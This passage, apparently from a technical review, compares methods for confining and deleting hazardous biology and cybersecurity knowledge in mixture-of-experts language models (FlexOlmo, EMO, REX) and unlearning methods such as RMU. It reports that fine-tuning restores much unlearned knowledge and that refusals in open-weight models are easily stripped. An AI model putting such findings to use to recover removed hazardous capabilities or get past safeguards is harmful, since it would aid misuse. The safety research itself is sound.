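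Restoring the model's performance on the US medical licensing exam took about 500 million tokens of further training on medical text. A single modern AI chip could do this training in a few hours, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Finding that much text is easy for medicine but presumably much harder for weapons.

Patel also found that the method worked better when only some of the text was labelled than when all of it was, and takes this as a likely sign that the method tolerates labelling errors. Isolation improved with model size. Patel still planned to cover virology and nuclear physics, and says the project is most likely to fail through incomplete isolation in these more complex subjects.

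### Joining experts that never trained together

In DEMix, the layers shared by all the experts also learned some of each collection. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by freezing those layers before any expert is trained on its data. The method was developed for private data rather than weapons knowledge, so that hospitals, publishers and other data owners could contribute to a shared model without handing over their data, and could withdraw later.

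The researchers begin with a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner takes a copy and turns every feed-forward block into two experts, both initially identical to the original block. The owner freezes one of them, along with the attention layers, and trains the other on 50 billion tokens of private data. Because every owner's expert learns to work with the same frozen expert, the owners' experts also work fairly well with one another. Without this step, the combined model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 in a smaller test with four experts.

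The router poses a similar problem, because a normal router learns by comparing all the experts on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each owner trains only the row of the router's matrix that scores their own expert. The row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so it already gives high scores to similar text. To combine the experts, the researchers stack the rows into a single matrix. They also add a negative number $b_i$ to each new expert's score, since it has only ever competed with the public expert and will now face several others. If $r_i$ is its row, expert *i* beats the public expert on token *x* when

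$$r_i\cdot x+b_i>r_{\text{pub}}\cdot x$$

To leave a dataset out, the developer deletes its expert and the matching row. No other part of the model was trained on that dataset, so none of it remains. Deleting all the added experts leaves the original public model.

The final version has the public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks.

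News is an easy subject to remove, though, as their other scores make clear. The middle rows here come from ordinary copies of the public model that the researchers trained further on a single dataset:

| Model | MMLU | Mathematics | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Public model, further trained on mathematics | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
| Public model, further trained on code | 29.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 |
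| FlexOlmo with all eight experts | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

The public model scored 76.0 on news writing even though the researchers had filtered news articles out of its data, so removing the news expert could lower the full model's score by only about five points. Code would have been a more revealing test. The public model scored only 1.1 on code, but further training on mathematics alone raised its score to 15.8, close to the full model's 17.2. Deleting the code expert but keeping the mathematics expert would probably leave much of the programming ability intact.

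The guarantee covers a dataset, not everything the model knows about a subject. A developer could put every labelled virology paper into one expert, delete that expert, and still find knowledge of virology in the experts for academic papers and medicine.

The full model did well against an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the combined data. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. The ordinary model averaged 46.3 with the same training compute, which covered only half the data, and 51.5 with twice the compute and all the data. Vetted users would therefore lose little or nothing at a given training budget, but the full model needs more compute to run because it uses about 20 billion parameters for each token, compared with 7 billion for the public model.

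If this method were applied to a hazardous subject, the public model would be trained on filtered data. It would lose the same capabilities as other data-filtered models and have the same weakness when the filter misses a document. The developer could then train a virology expert for vetted users without repeating the main training run, as with the low-rank adapters in the GRAM experiments.

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, tested a similar arrangement in which experts are chosen separately for each request. They froze Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, added 16 private experts to each of two late layers, and trained these experts on examples of tool use, such as calling a search function correctly. A user's verified credentials determine whether those two layers use the private experts or the original ones, and the prompt cannot change this. In 96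 attempts that the system should have refused, no private expert ran.

Ordinary users lose nothing compared with the original model, since its parameters don't change. The benefit to authorized users is less certain. The success rate rose from 50.7% to 72.0% on a test of 75 tool-use problems, but fell from 15.0% to 14.4% on a test of 160 harder problems. Huang and Singh note that the public model may have the same abilities by other means. If a finished model already knows virology, restricting access to additional virology experts would protect only what those experts had added.

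### Experts that sort themselves by subject

Doing without labels is attractive mainly because nobody has to sort a trillion tokens by subject. In Monet, Park and colleagues tried to make experts specialize cleanly by using 262,144 extremely small ones in each layer. To save memory, they stored 512 left halves and 512 right halves, and each left-right pair counts as an expert. The 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 35.2% on MMLU, half a point below a dense model of about the same size.

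After training, they ran questions from 14 subjects through the model. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly there as in any other subject. On average about 2% of the experts belonged to each subject. The researchers deleted one subject's experts at a time and measured the change in accuracy, in points:

| Experts deleted | Biology | Chemistry | Health | Physics |
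|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −4.7 | −0.7 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| Chemistry | −2.4 | −5.5 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Health | +0.6 | −1.0 | −3.2 | +0.7 |

This result is much cleaner than the one for OLMoE, and it is a rare case in which someone removed chemistry and scored neighbouring subjects separately. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered the biology score by 2.4 points, nearly half as much as it lowered the chemistry score. Some of that drop may be noise, since deleting the economics experts raised the biology score by 1.4 points. But the drop is larger than that rise, and one would expect biology to suffer because much of it is chemistry.

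The drops look small partly because the model started only about 10 points above guessing, with a score of 35.2% on MMLU as a whole. Losing 5 points in a subject could therefore mean losing half of what it knew there. The other half may be stored in experts that several subjects share, which the researchers' rule doesn't remove.

Programming languages separated better. When the Python experts were deleted from a version of Monet trained on code, the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points. The average drop for the other five languages was 1.1 points. Python has its own syntax, which probably makes it easy for a router to recognize, whereas chemistry and virology share most of their vocabulary with related fields.

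In Monet, each stored half belongs to 512 experts, so a developer can block a particular pairing but can't erase its parameters without damaging hundreds of other experts. If the model's weights are open, anyone who downloads them could remove the block.

EMO uses ordinary experts, 128 per layer, and gets them to specialize by exploiting the fact that a document usually sticks to one subject. A standard router picks 8 experts for each token independently. In EMO, the router first picks a pool of experts for the whole document, and every token must then choose from that pool. If $p_t$ is the list of probabilities that the router gives to the experts at token *t*, the pool is

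$$\mathcal{D}=\text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the document and *d* is the size of the pool. With *d* = 32, a paper on influenza gets the 32 experts that the router favours on average across the paper. Another paper on influenza will tend to get a similar pool, and those experts gradually become the ones that know about influenza. No one has to tell the model what the paper is about.

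The usual penalty for uneven use of experts makes it harder to keep each document within its pool. Training programs normally compute the penalty over only a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts. Wang and colleagues computed it over many more documents, so that different documents use different experts but each can stay within its pool. They also varied the pool size, *d*, at random between 8 and 127, because a model trained with a single pool size did badly at any other.

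The model has 14 billion parameters, uses 1 billion of them per token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. A standard model was trained on the same data for comparison. The first model's experts grouped text by topics such as US politics or health and wellness. With all its experts in place, it scored 42.8% on MMLU, against 42.4% for the standard model. Specialization made it slightly worse on the other four measures, by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

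The main experiment measured how well a subject survives when the model keeps only the experts most relevant to it:

| Share of experts kept | Points lost by EMO | Points lost by the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

A single worked example was enough to find a good set of experts to keep. This is useful for running a large model on a small computer, which was the purpose of the experiment, but it doesn't show that deleting the virology experts would remove virology just as neatly. If two groups of experts each contained enough knowledge of virology to answer the questions, keeping either group would preserve the score, so deleting only one would achieve little.

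There is reason to suspect that kind of duplication in EMO. With *d* drawn evenly between 8 and 127, the average document could use about 67 of the router's 127 experts, so virology papers could easily have trained experts outside the core group. One further expert is always active and, like the attention mechanism, is trained on every document. Wang and colleagues mention restricting biomedical experts as a possible use of their method, but leave it to future work.

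### Labels or emergent boundaries

Labelling the data lets the developer choose which knowledge can be removed. An expert trained on papers labelled "virology" learns virology, so the developer knows before training what will be lost if that expert is removed. However, the easiest labels to obtain record a text's source rather than its subject. The choice is also hard to revise. If a new hazard comes to light after training, no expert corresponds to it, and the knowledge is already spread through the rest of the model.

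When experts specialize on their own, the developer can define the hazard after training and with far fewer examples. A handful of questions can be used to look for the relevant experts. However, the experts divide up knowledge in whatever way helps predict text. A group that covers health and wellness doesn't help a developer who wants to remove knowledge of how to enhance pathogens but keep advice on flu vaccines. The division may not follow subjects at all. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites work on an open Qwen model in which experts specialize in types of fact, such as the capitals of countries.

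For hazardous knowledge, labels seem the better choice. The line between dangerous and ordinary virology reflects a judgement about misuse, and next-token prediction gives a model no reason to draw it. Patel's result with partial labels suggests that a developer could label only a reliable sample and let the experts absorb the rest. It matters a great deal whether that holds for a narrow subject, where the sample would be small and the neighbouring subjects closely related.

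None of these experiments answers that, because none removed a hazardous subject. Patel removed medicine, Shi and colleagues removed news, and Gururangan and colleagues removed broad collections of ordinary text. Park and colleagues removed biology and chemistry, but as whole exam subjects, without trying to separate the dangerous part. For virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity, the evidence on reserving parts of a model during training still comes from the labelled modules Roland and colleagues tested in a dense model.

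The emergent case would be fairly easy to check, because Wang and colleagues have released both EMO and the standard model trained on the same data. Anyone could find the experts each model uses most on virology papers, delete them, and test what remains on virology, general biology and everything else.

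## Moving hazardous knowledge into new experts of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM confine knowledge of a subject while the model is first learning it, so they don't work on a model that is already trained. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), a method for trained models. It adds new experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model, moves the hazardous knowledge into them with a short round of further training, and deletes them before release.

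REX is meant mainly for open-weight models, where refusals offer little protection. The policy institute RAND reports in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that its researchers found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" in tests to strip the refusals from capable open-weight models.

### Copying, weakening and retraining

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 have 40 layers of 256 experts, and Gemma 4 has 30 layers of 128. All three run 8 experts per token, plus a block that is always on. REX adds eight target experts to every layer. The researchers targeted biosecurity and cybersecurity in separate runs. They took the target text from the collections that Li and colleagues released with WMDP, and used educational web pages as general text. The biology collection contains the research papers on which the test questions are based.

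REX first decides which experts to copy. It counts how often the router picks each expert on the two kinds of text and takes the difference:

$$\Delta_i=f_i^{\text{target}}-f_i^{\text{general}}$$

In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the share of target tokens and the share of general tokens for which the router picks them. It also copies their rows of the router's matrix. For example, an expert picked for 9% of target tokens and 2% of general ones ranks above an expert picked for 12% and 11%, because its difference is seven points rather than one.

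A copy starts with the same router scores as its source, so the two compete for the same tokens. REX therefore scales the source experts to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their original strength, depending on the model and domain. Jin and colleagues explain that zeroing the sources would severely damage general ability, while leaving them unchanged would mean far more training to relocate the knowledge. Even partial scaling could damage adjacent knowledge. An expert activated much more by biology papers than by web pages probably helps with biology in general, and the public model keeps only the weakened original.

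Training then follows rules much like SGTM's. Among the experts, target text updates only the target experts, and general text updates only the original ones. Both kinds of text update the router, while the attention mechanism, the embeddings and the always-on block stay frozen. REX also prevents the router from selecting target experts on general text. Because the original experts no longer learn from target text, Jin and colleagues expect the hazardous knowledge in them to fade, as neural networks tend to forget what they are no longer trained on.

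"Relocation" is a slightly misleading word because, in four of the six runs, the target experts learned nothing new about the target domain. The researchers set these experts' learning rate to zero, so they remained copies of the originals with a little added noise. In those runs, training only adjusted the router to use the copies and caused the originals to forget the target domain.

Two penalties steer the router. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of routing weight that the target experts receive in a batch. The first penalty sets a floor on that share for target text and a ceiling for general text:

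$$P_{\text{target}}=w_1\max(0,\ a-\bar z),\qquad P_{\text{general}}=w_2\max(0,\ \bar z-b)$$

Here *a* is the floor, *b* is the ceiling, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how heavily each penalty counts. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the floor was 0.75 and the ceiling was 0.02. If the target experts get 0.60 of the weight on a batch of virology papers, they are 0.15 below the floor, and the penalty pushes the router to give them more weight.

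The second penalty is needed because the bar on target experts applies only during this training. In ordinary use the router scores every expert, and a target expert runs whenever its score reaches the top eight, even if it then gets little weight. The penalty is the average over general tokens of

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\bigr)$$

where $s_K$ is the lowest score that still makes the top *K* among the original experts and $h_{\max}$ is the best score of any target expert. With a margin $\delta$ of 0.1, if $s_K$ is 1.50 and $h_{\max}$ is 1.45, the penalty is 0.05. It disappears once the best target expert scores 1.40 or less.

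After this training, REX deletes the target experts. Much hazardous knowledge remains in the other parameters, so Jin and colleagues lightly apply RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, to the expert blocks in three early layers. They then put the target experts back and post-train the whole model on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, without masking anything. They rely on the router to send target-related text to the target experts, so that anything the model relearns about the subject is stored there. Finally, they delete those experts again to produce the public model.

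The training before post-training takes little compute. Relocation took about 273 million tokens for biology on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and about 12 million for cybersecurity, where less target text was available. But the source scaling, learning rates and cleanup settings vary across the six runs, so a developer should expect to tune them.

### Two ways to count the loss

These are the scores after the cleanup and before post-training. Each cell gives the original model, then the full model, then the excised model:

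| Model and domain | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 / 80.8 / 32.4 | 82.4 / 80.1 / 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 / 61.9 / 29.6 | 85.0 / 82.4 / 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 / 71.0 / 33.6 | 74.3 / 72.6 / 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 / 46.5 / 28.2 | 82.4 / 81.4 / 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 / 52.8 / 26.3 | 85.0 / 84.4 / 84.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 / 38.9 / 29.4 | 74.3 / 72.5 / 71.9 |

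On Qwen3.5, deleting the biology experts lowers the WMDP score by 48.4 points, to not far above chance. It also lowers the MMLU score by 2.9 points, from 80.1% to 77.2%. The abstract's figure of less than 3 points refers to this drop, but the final MMLU score is 5.2 points below that of the model the developer started with.

Following the same model through each stage explains the gap:

| Stage | WMDP biology, full | WMDP biology, excised | MMLU, full | MMLU, excised |
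|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | – | 82.4 | – |
| After relocation | 81.8 | 62.9 | 80.4 | 78.6 |
| After cleanup | 80.8 | 32.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| After post-training | 81.7 | 42.8 | 80.7 | 78.7 |

Relocation alone lowered MMLU by 2.0 points. Excision lowered it by another 1.8 and the cleanup by 1.4, for a total of 5.2. The full model had already lost 2.3 of those points, because it went through relocation and contains the cleaned parameters, so it scores only 2.9 points above the excised model. That difference is the right measure of the effect of having the target experts, but a member of the public who receives the excised model instead of the original loses all 5.2 points.

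Jin and colleagues report a median change of 0.6 points in general performance across 48 comparisons between full and excised models, on MMLU and three other tests. The median loss is just under two points when the same excised models are compared with the original model, given the same post-training where applicable.

The third useful comparison, with a model trained on filtered data, isn't available because it would require pretraining each model again without the target text. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 5.2-point loss filtering would also have caused.

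### Twenty points in biology and health

The loss isn't spread evenly. Jin and colleagues split MMLU into ten biology and health subjects, which supply 15% of the questions, and everything else. On Qwen3.5, accuracy on the ten subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while accuracy on the rest fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Weighting the two groups by their share of the questions gives the overall scores, to within rounding:

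$$0.15\times 86.9+0.85\times 81.7\approx 82.5$$

$$0.15\times 66.9+0.85\times 79.0\approx 77.2$$

The ten subjects account for 3.0 points of the overall loss (0.15 × 20.0), and the other 47 account for 2.3 (0.85 × 2.7). More than half of the extra mistakes therefore come from about a seventh of the test. After correction for guessing, accuracy on the biology and health questions fell from about 83% to about 56%, a relative drop of roughly a third.

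Some of that loss is presumably intended. The paper doesn't name the ten subjects, but *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) uses a group of ten MMLU biology subjects that is probably the same. That group includes virology, which is close to the target domain, alongside anatomy, nutrition, human aging, medical genetics and professional medicine. If virology supplied a tenth of the questions and fell from 87% to guessing, it would account for about 6 of the 20 points. The other nine subjects would still have fallen by about 15 points on average, enough for a medical student to notice.

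The other runs show the same pattern. Each cell gives the original model, then the excised model before post-training, then the excised model after it:

| Model and domain | Adjacent subjects | All other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9 / 66.9 / 72.8 | 81.7 / 79.0 / 79.7 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7 / 68.2 / 76.8 | 84.4 / 83.2 / 83.5 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5 / 59.8 / 66.5 | 73.1 / 70.3 / 71.2 |
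| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8 / 58.5 / 65.3 | 82.5 / 81.4 / 81.8 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4 / 72.1 / 77.4 | 85.0 / 84.4 / 84.2 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7 / 47.3 / 59.2 | 74.5 / 72.7 / 73.8 |

Post-training recovers part of the loss. On Qwen3.5, it recovers 5.9 of the 20 points lost on the ten subjects, leaving them 14.1 points below the original model. In biology, the remaining gap is 11.9 points on Intern-S2 and 15.0 on Gemma 4.

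Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5 lowered its overall MMLU score by 1.7 points, but its score on the four adjacent computer science subjects fell by 23.3 points. Those subjects make up only 3% of the questions, so their drop lowers the overall score by just 0.7 points. With so few questions, the margin of error for the four subjects is four or five points, and if one of them is computer security, a good part of the drop is deliberate. Still, a programmer using the public version of Qwen3.5 would have a noticeably weaker model than the overall MMLU score suggests.

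### How much knowledge the new experts hold

The routing measurements suggest that the router learned to send biology and cybersecurity text to the target experts. Before relocation, these experts received 17–27% of the routing weight on biology papers, because they had inherited their sources' scores. Afterwards they received 65–76%, although they make up only 3–6% of the experts. On cybersecurity text, their share rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. On general text, it stayed much lower, but not always as low as intended. On Intern-S2, the biology experts still received 20.2% of the weight on general text, ten times the ceiling the first penalty was meant to enforce.

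The researchers didn't measure how much ordinary biology text was routed to the removable experts. This would have been the most useful number for judging the effect on adjacent knowledge, since a high share for immunology or botany papers would mean that those subjects depended on experts due for deletion.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether deleting any eight experts per layer would have the same effect. On Intern-S2, after relocation and before the cleanup, they removed eight random original experts from each layer and kept the new ones. Over five random draws, the WMDP biology score averaged 78.9%, against 79.4% with nothing deleted. Removing the eight target experts instead lowered it to 64.3%. Overall MMLU was almost the same either way, at 82.4% and 82.3%.

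So the target experts matter for biology in a way that random ones don't. But the control is fairly easy to pass, because a random expert in an evenly used layer handles only about one-thirtieth of the tokens, while the target experts handle most of the biology. The comparison would have been tougher if it had removed eight experts that another subject uses heavily, or scored the ten biology and health subjects separately after each random deletion.

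The 48.4-point drop on Qwen3.5 may overstate how much knowledge is stored in the new experts. Jin and colleagues argue that the whole drop reflects such knowledge, because the full and excised models differ only in those experts, and putting them back raises the score from 32.4% to 80.8%. However, the excised model still scored 62.9% before the cleanup, so its remaining parameters held enough biology to answer about half of the questions without guessing. The cleanup changed only three of the 40 layers, and most of that knowledge is probably still in the others. The cleanup scrambles the model's internal activity on biology text in those three layers, and the target experts there seem to let the text bypass much of the damage. If so, part of the 48.4 points reflects knowledge that the public model still has but can't use.

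The scores before cleanup are a more reliable guide to what deletion removes. Deletion alone lowered biology scores by 18.9 points on Qwen3.5, 15.1 on Intern-S2 and 6.0 on Gemma 4.

An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, raises a further doubt about the routing penalties. They ran it on Intern-S2 biology, again before the cleanup:

| Version of REX | WMDP, full | WMDP, excised | MMLU, excised |
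|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.4 | 64.3 | 82.3 |
| Target experts allowed to run on general text | 80.7 | 65.9 | 82.2 |
| No routing penalties | 84.0 | 70.2 | 83.6 |
| Gradient masking only | 84.2 | 68.4 | 83.3 |

With the complete method, the excised model scores lowest on hazardous knowledge, 4.1 points below gradient masking alone. But the full model's score also drops by 4.8 points, so the gap between the two versions is no wider. In this test, the additions seem to have made both versions worse at biology instead of moving more biology knowledge into the new experts. Each row is a single run, so differences of about a point mean little.

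### The full model, and arithmetic in Gemma 4

Vetted users receive the full model after post-training. In the six runs, it scored 2.3–6.0 points lower on WMDP and 0.2–1.5 points lower on MMLU than the original model with the same post-training. These losses are modest, and the result is much better for biologists than that of the strictly masked version of SGTM. The researchers don't report the full model's score on adjacent subjects.

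Before post-training, the full model sometimes did much worse than the original. On Intern-S2, it scored 61.9% on hazardous biology, against 83.4% for the original, because the cleanup had harmed it even with the target experts in place. Post-training raised the score to 78.6%, even though the researchers had removed life-science material from the training data. The model can't have learned enough virology from that data to gain 17 points, so the cleanup must have blocked knowledge that was still there.

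A developer using REX could instead give vetted users the original model, so that they lose nothing. The advantage of the full model is that one post-training run yields both versions, whereas the original would need its own run. REX is useful to a developer who hasn't yet released the original weights, but it can do little once they are public, because anyone who wants the hazardous knowledge can download them.

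In tests by Jin and colleagues, Gemma 4 unexpectedly got worse at arithmetic. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 71.4% to 53.6% when they removed the cybersecurity experts. Nearly half of that drop was present with the experts still in place, when the model scored 63.1%. After post-training, the model without those experts scored 69.9%, compared with 72.2% for the original model given the same post-training.

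Losing school arithmetic hurt the model without hindering attackers. The quick recovery suggests that training had disrupted the skill rather than erased it, or perhaps had changed only the format of the model's answers, since the test accepted only exact matches. The cleanup may have contributed, because its learning rate was 20 to 200 times higher in this run than in the others, but the paper doesn't report the arithmetic scores after each stage that would be needed to check. MMLU fell by only 2.4 points in the same run, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

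### Unlearning without new experts

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods, using the same target and general text. Several destroyed the model's general abilities, including gradient ascent, which trains the model to be worse at predicting the target text. In biology, gradient ascent cut the WMDP score to about 25% and the MMLU score to below 30%. RMU was the strongest overall. On Qwen3.5, it lowered WMDP biology to 44.1% and left MMLU unchanged at 82.4%.

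Then the researchers gave every model the same post-training:

| Model and domain | RMU, before and after | REX, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 44.1 → 78.3 | 32.4 → 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.6 → 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 29.2 → 60.8 | 33.6 → 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 27.5 → 40.6 | 28.2 → 27.3 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 35.7 → 51.2 | 26.3 → 29.8 |
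| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 26.8 → 35.7 | 29.4 → 34.0 |

In biology, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 with RMU ended close to the original models, while REX kept more than half of its removal on all three models. Doshi and Stickland had earlier found a similar recovery after applying RMU to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its WMDP biology score fell from 71.0% to 10.8% (below guessing, because the model often gave no answer), then rose to 72.0% after 1,000 steps of training on ordinary web pages. In most cases they needed only 100 steps.

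REX's advantage in cybersecurity is smaller. On Gemma 4 its score was only 1.5 points below that of the best unlearning method, a difference within the margin of error, and that method left MMLU 1.2 points higher than REX did.

For adjacent knowledge, the most informative comparison is a control in which Jin and colleagues applied REX's cleanup to the original Intern-S2, with no relocation or excision:

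| Version of Intern-S2 | Hazardous biology | Biology and health subjects | Other subjects | Hazardous biology after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4 | 88.7 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Cleanup only | 33.3 | 85.8 | 84.2 | 81.0 |
| REX, excised | 29.6 | 68.2 | 83.2 | 55.0 |

The cleanup alone achieves nearly the same WMDP score and lowers scores on adjacent subjects by 2.9 points instead of 20.5. That makes it look like the better choice before any further training, but almost all of its benefit is gone after 250 million tokens of unrelated training.

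### Real removal or avoidable damage

Jin and colleagues interpret this contrast as a sign that REX works. Unlearning suppresses the answers to the test but leaves the surrounding biology, which helps to bring the answers back. Excision removes the knowledge itself, along with related knowledge. On this view, a developer should be suspicious of a method that leaves general biology untouched, and the 20-point loss results from genuine removal.

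Dangerous biology rests on ordinary biology, and among these methods REX lost the most adjacent knowledge and its removal lasted best. But REX differs from the cleanup in several ways, so the comparison can't show that losing adjacent knowledge made the removal last. Losing that knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee a lasting removal. RMU on Gemma 4 lowered scores on the biology and health subjects to 60.4%, about as far as REX's 59.8%, but its WMDP score still rebounded by 31.6 points, compared with 7.7 for REX.

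Sondej and Yang (2025) found nearly the opposite relationship in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They ran unlearning 50 times and then tried to reverse it by fine-tuning. They divided each run at the point where the model's loss on the text it was supposed to retain had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning usually restored what the model had forgotten after that point, but not what it had forgotten before.

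Sondej and Yang argue that careless unlearning breaks general features that harmful and harmless facts share. When they made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, the same update weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain by 84% as much. An attacker's training text relies on the shared features too, so training on it repairs them and the unlearned facts return. To prevent this, Sondej and Yang remove the common features from each update before applying it. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they report a lasting reduction in WMDP accuracy more than 30 times as large as circuit breaking's, with a thirtieth of the disruption to general text.

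Their task was easier than REX's in one respect, because they removed particular facts instead of a whole field. They unlearned simple sentences written from a selected set of test questions, 144 of them in biology. The knowledge needed to make a weapon may not reduce to such a list. Even so, the result shows that lasting removal doesn't have to cause broad damage.

REX's figures also suggest that some of the damage was avoidable. The biology and health subjects regained 30–42% of their losses during post-training on data without life-science material. The model could hardly have relearned anatomy or nutrition from such data, so that share of the loss was disruption rather than removal of knowledge. On Intern-S2, deleting the target experts lowered the overall MMLU score by only about one point. Even if that whole drop came from the ten adjacent subjects, which make up 15% of the test, it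 would explain a fall of only about 7 points in them, but they fell by 20.5. Unless the deletion improved other subjects, most of the adjacent loss came from weakening the source experts, the relocation training and the cleanup.

The choice of training text is a likely cause. REX learned to separate biology research papers from educational web pages, not hazardous biology from harmless biology. The papers contain much ordinary cell biology, and the routing penalty pushes every token in them towards the experts that REX will delete. Roland and colleagues guarded against a version of this problem in GRAM by including scientific papers in their general text.

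A better collection already exists. Li and colleagues released papers from across general biology, excluding those used to write the hazardous questions, so that others could train models to retain that knowledge. They didn't use these papers themselves because RMU worked better when the text to retain was very different from the text to forget. A simple experiment would be to add the papers to REX's general text, so that the original experts train on immunology and genetics while the target experts are switched off.

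Moving hazardous knowledge into new experts of a finished model might not work well. Li and colleagues worried that text similar to the hazardous material would teach the model what it was supposed to lose. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning with Li and colleagues' original collections was difficult, especially in biology. It instead used questions and answers that a language model generated from the papers in those collections. A developer might find that each point of medical performance regained also brought back some hazardous biology knowledge.

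The loss also depends on how a model stores the two kinds of knowledge, which can vary between models even for the same subject. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* tests medicine, chemistry and earth science in models trained to separate biology to different degrees. Under one unlearning method, the most tangled model lost about four times as much on those subjects as the well-separated models did when they forgot the same amount of biology. Under RMU, there was no clear difference.

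On balance, the 20-point loss is poor evidence that REX has removed anything, and much of the loss looks avoidable. The model's behavior under further training is better evidence of removal.

### Further training after release

The best evidence on this point comes from another control, in which Jin and colleagues post-trained the excised and cleaned model without putting the target experts back. Qwen3.5's WMDP biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, and Intern-S2's from 29.6% to 64.6%. The excised models had scored 62.9% and 64.3% before the cleanup, so post-training undid essentially all of the cleanup and none of the excision. Gemma 4 regained less, reaching 55.7% compared with 70.2% before the cleanup. In cybersecurity, all three models stayed at about 36%.

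REX's headline scores are lower because the target experts were present during post-training and handled most of the biology-related text, so the training didn't repair the scrambled layers. The public model doesn't include those experts, so someone who downloads and fine-tunes it is in much the same position as the researchers in this control. Biology scores above 60% may be a more realistic expectation than 42.8%. Post-training might have made the public model more stable, but Jin and colleagues didn't train it further.

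They also tested only ordinary training, on data from which they had removed life-science material, whereas a deliberate attacker would fine-tune on virology papers. Their test is far from the worst case, though it isn't trivial, since *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that text can bring back unlearned material merely by resembling it in sentence structure. In harder tests, Sondej and Yang trained their models on 80% of the hazardous facts for 100 passes and tested them on the other 20%, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. REX needs a test of that kind before anyone can compare its durability with that of filtering.

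Even without an attack, the result on Intern-S2 is weak. Its public version scores 55.0% on hazardous biology. Corrected for guessing, this means it knows about 40% of the answers, compared with 79% for the original after the same post-training. The reduction is real, but a model with that much knowledge can still help someone with bad intentions. Intern-S2 is designed for scientific work, and its knowledge of biology may be spread more widely than eight experts per layer can capture.

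Each run removed only one domain. A developer would probably want to remove biology and cybersecurity together, and the losses might add up or interfere with each other.

The REX results don't cover hazardous chemistry, because REX needs a collection of hazardous text to choose which experts to copy and to train the router. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) notes that nobody has publicly released such a collection to match the WMDP chemistry questions. The REX paper also doesn't give a separate score for general chemistry after the removal of biology. Chemistry is one of the "other subjects", whose average fell by between 1.2 and 2.8 points, and that average could easily hide a much larger drop in chemistry.

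## Routing for capability and routing for safety in one model

A developer who deletes the virology experts still needs the model to refuse harmful requests, because the public version can help with any hazard the developer left in place and, after REX, keeps some hazardous biology. The full model keeps all the hazardous knowledge, so it needs refusals even more. In a mixture-of-experts model, refusals may depend on which experts the router picks. A combined model would therefore need both capability routing, which sends virology text to the virology experts, and safety routing, which sends harmful requests through experts that support a refusal or a safe answer.

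No published experiment appears to combine routing for capability with routing for safety. Jin and colleagues tested REX on knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and instruction following, but not on refusals, and the studies of safety routing don't involve deleting experts that hold knowledge of a subject. Any conclusion about the combination has to be inferred from experiments on one kind of routing or the other.

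### Subject, harmfulness and wording

A router's choice of experts can depend on anything encoded in the numbers that represent each token. The router receives no label that marks a request as virology or as harmful.

In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared the routing of pairs of prompts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the routing probabilities are identical and rises as they differ. When the researchers changed coding and translation requests so that the model would refuse them, the routing changed little, with divergences of 0.035 for coding and 0.010 for translation. The divergence was 0.101 between harmful and harmless prompts matched for topic and structure, and 0.236 and 0.228 between randomly paired prompts.

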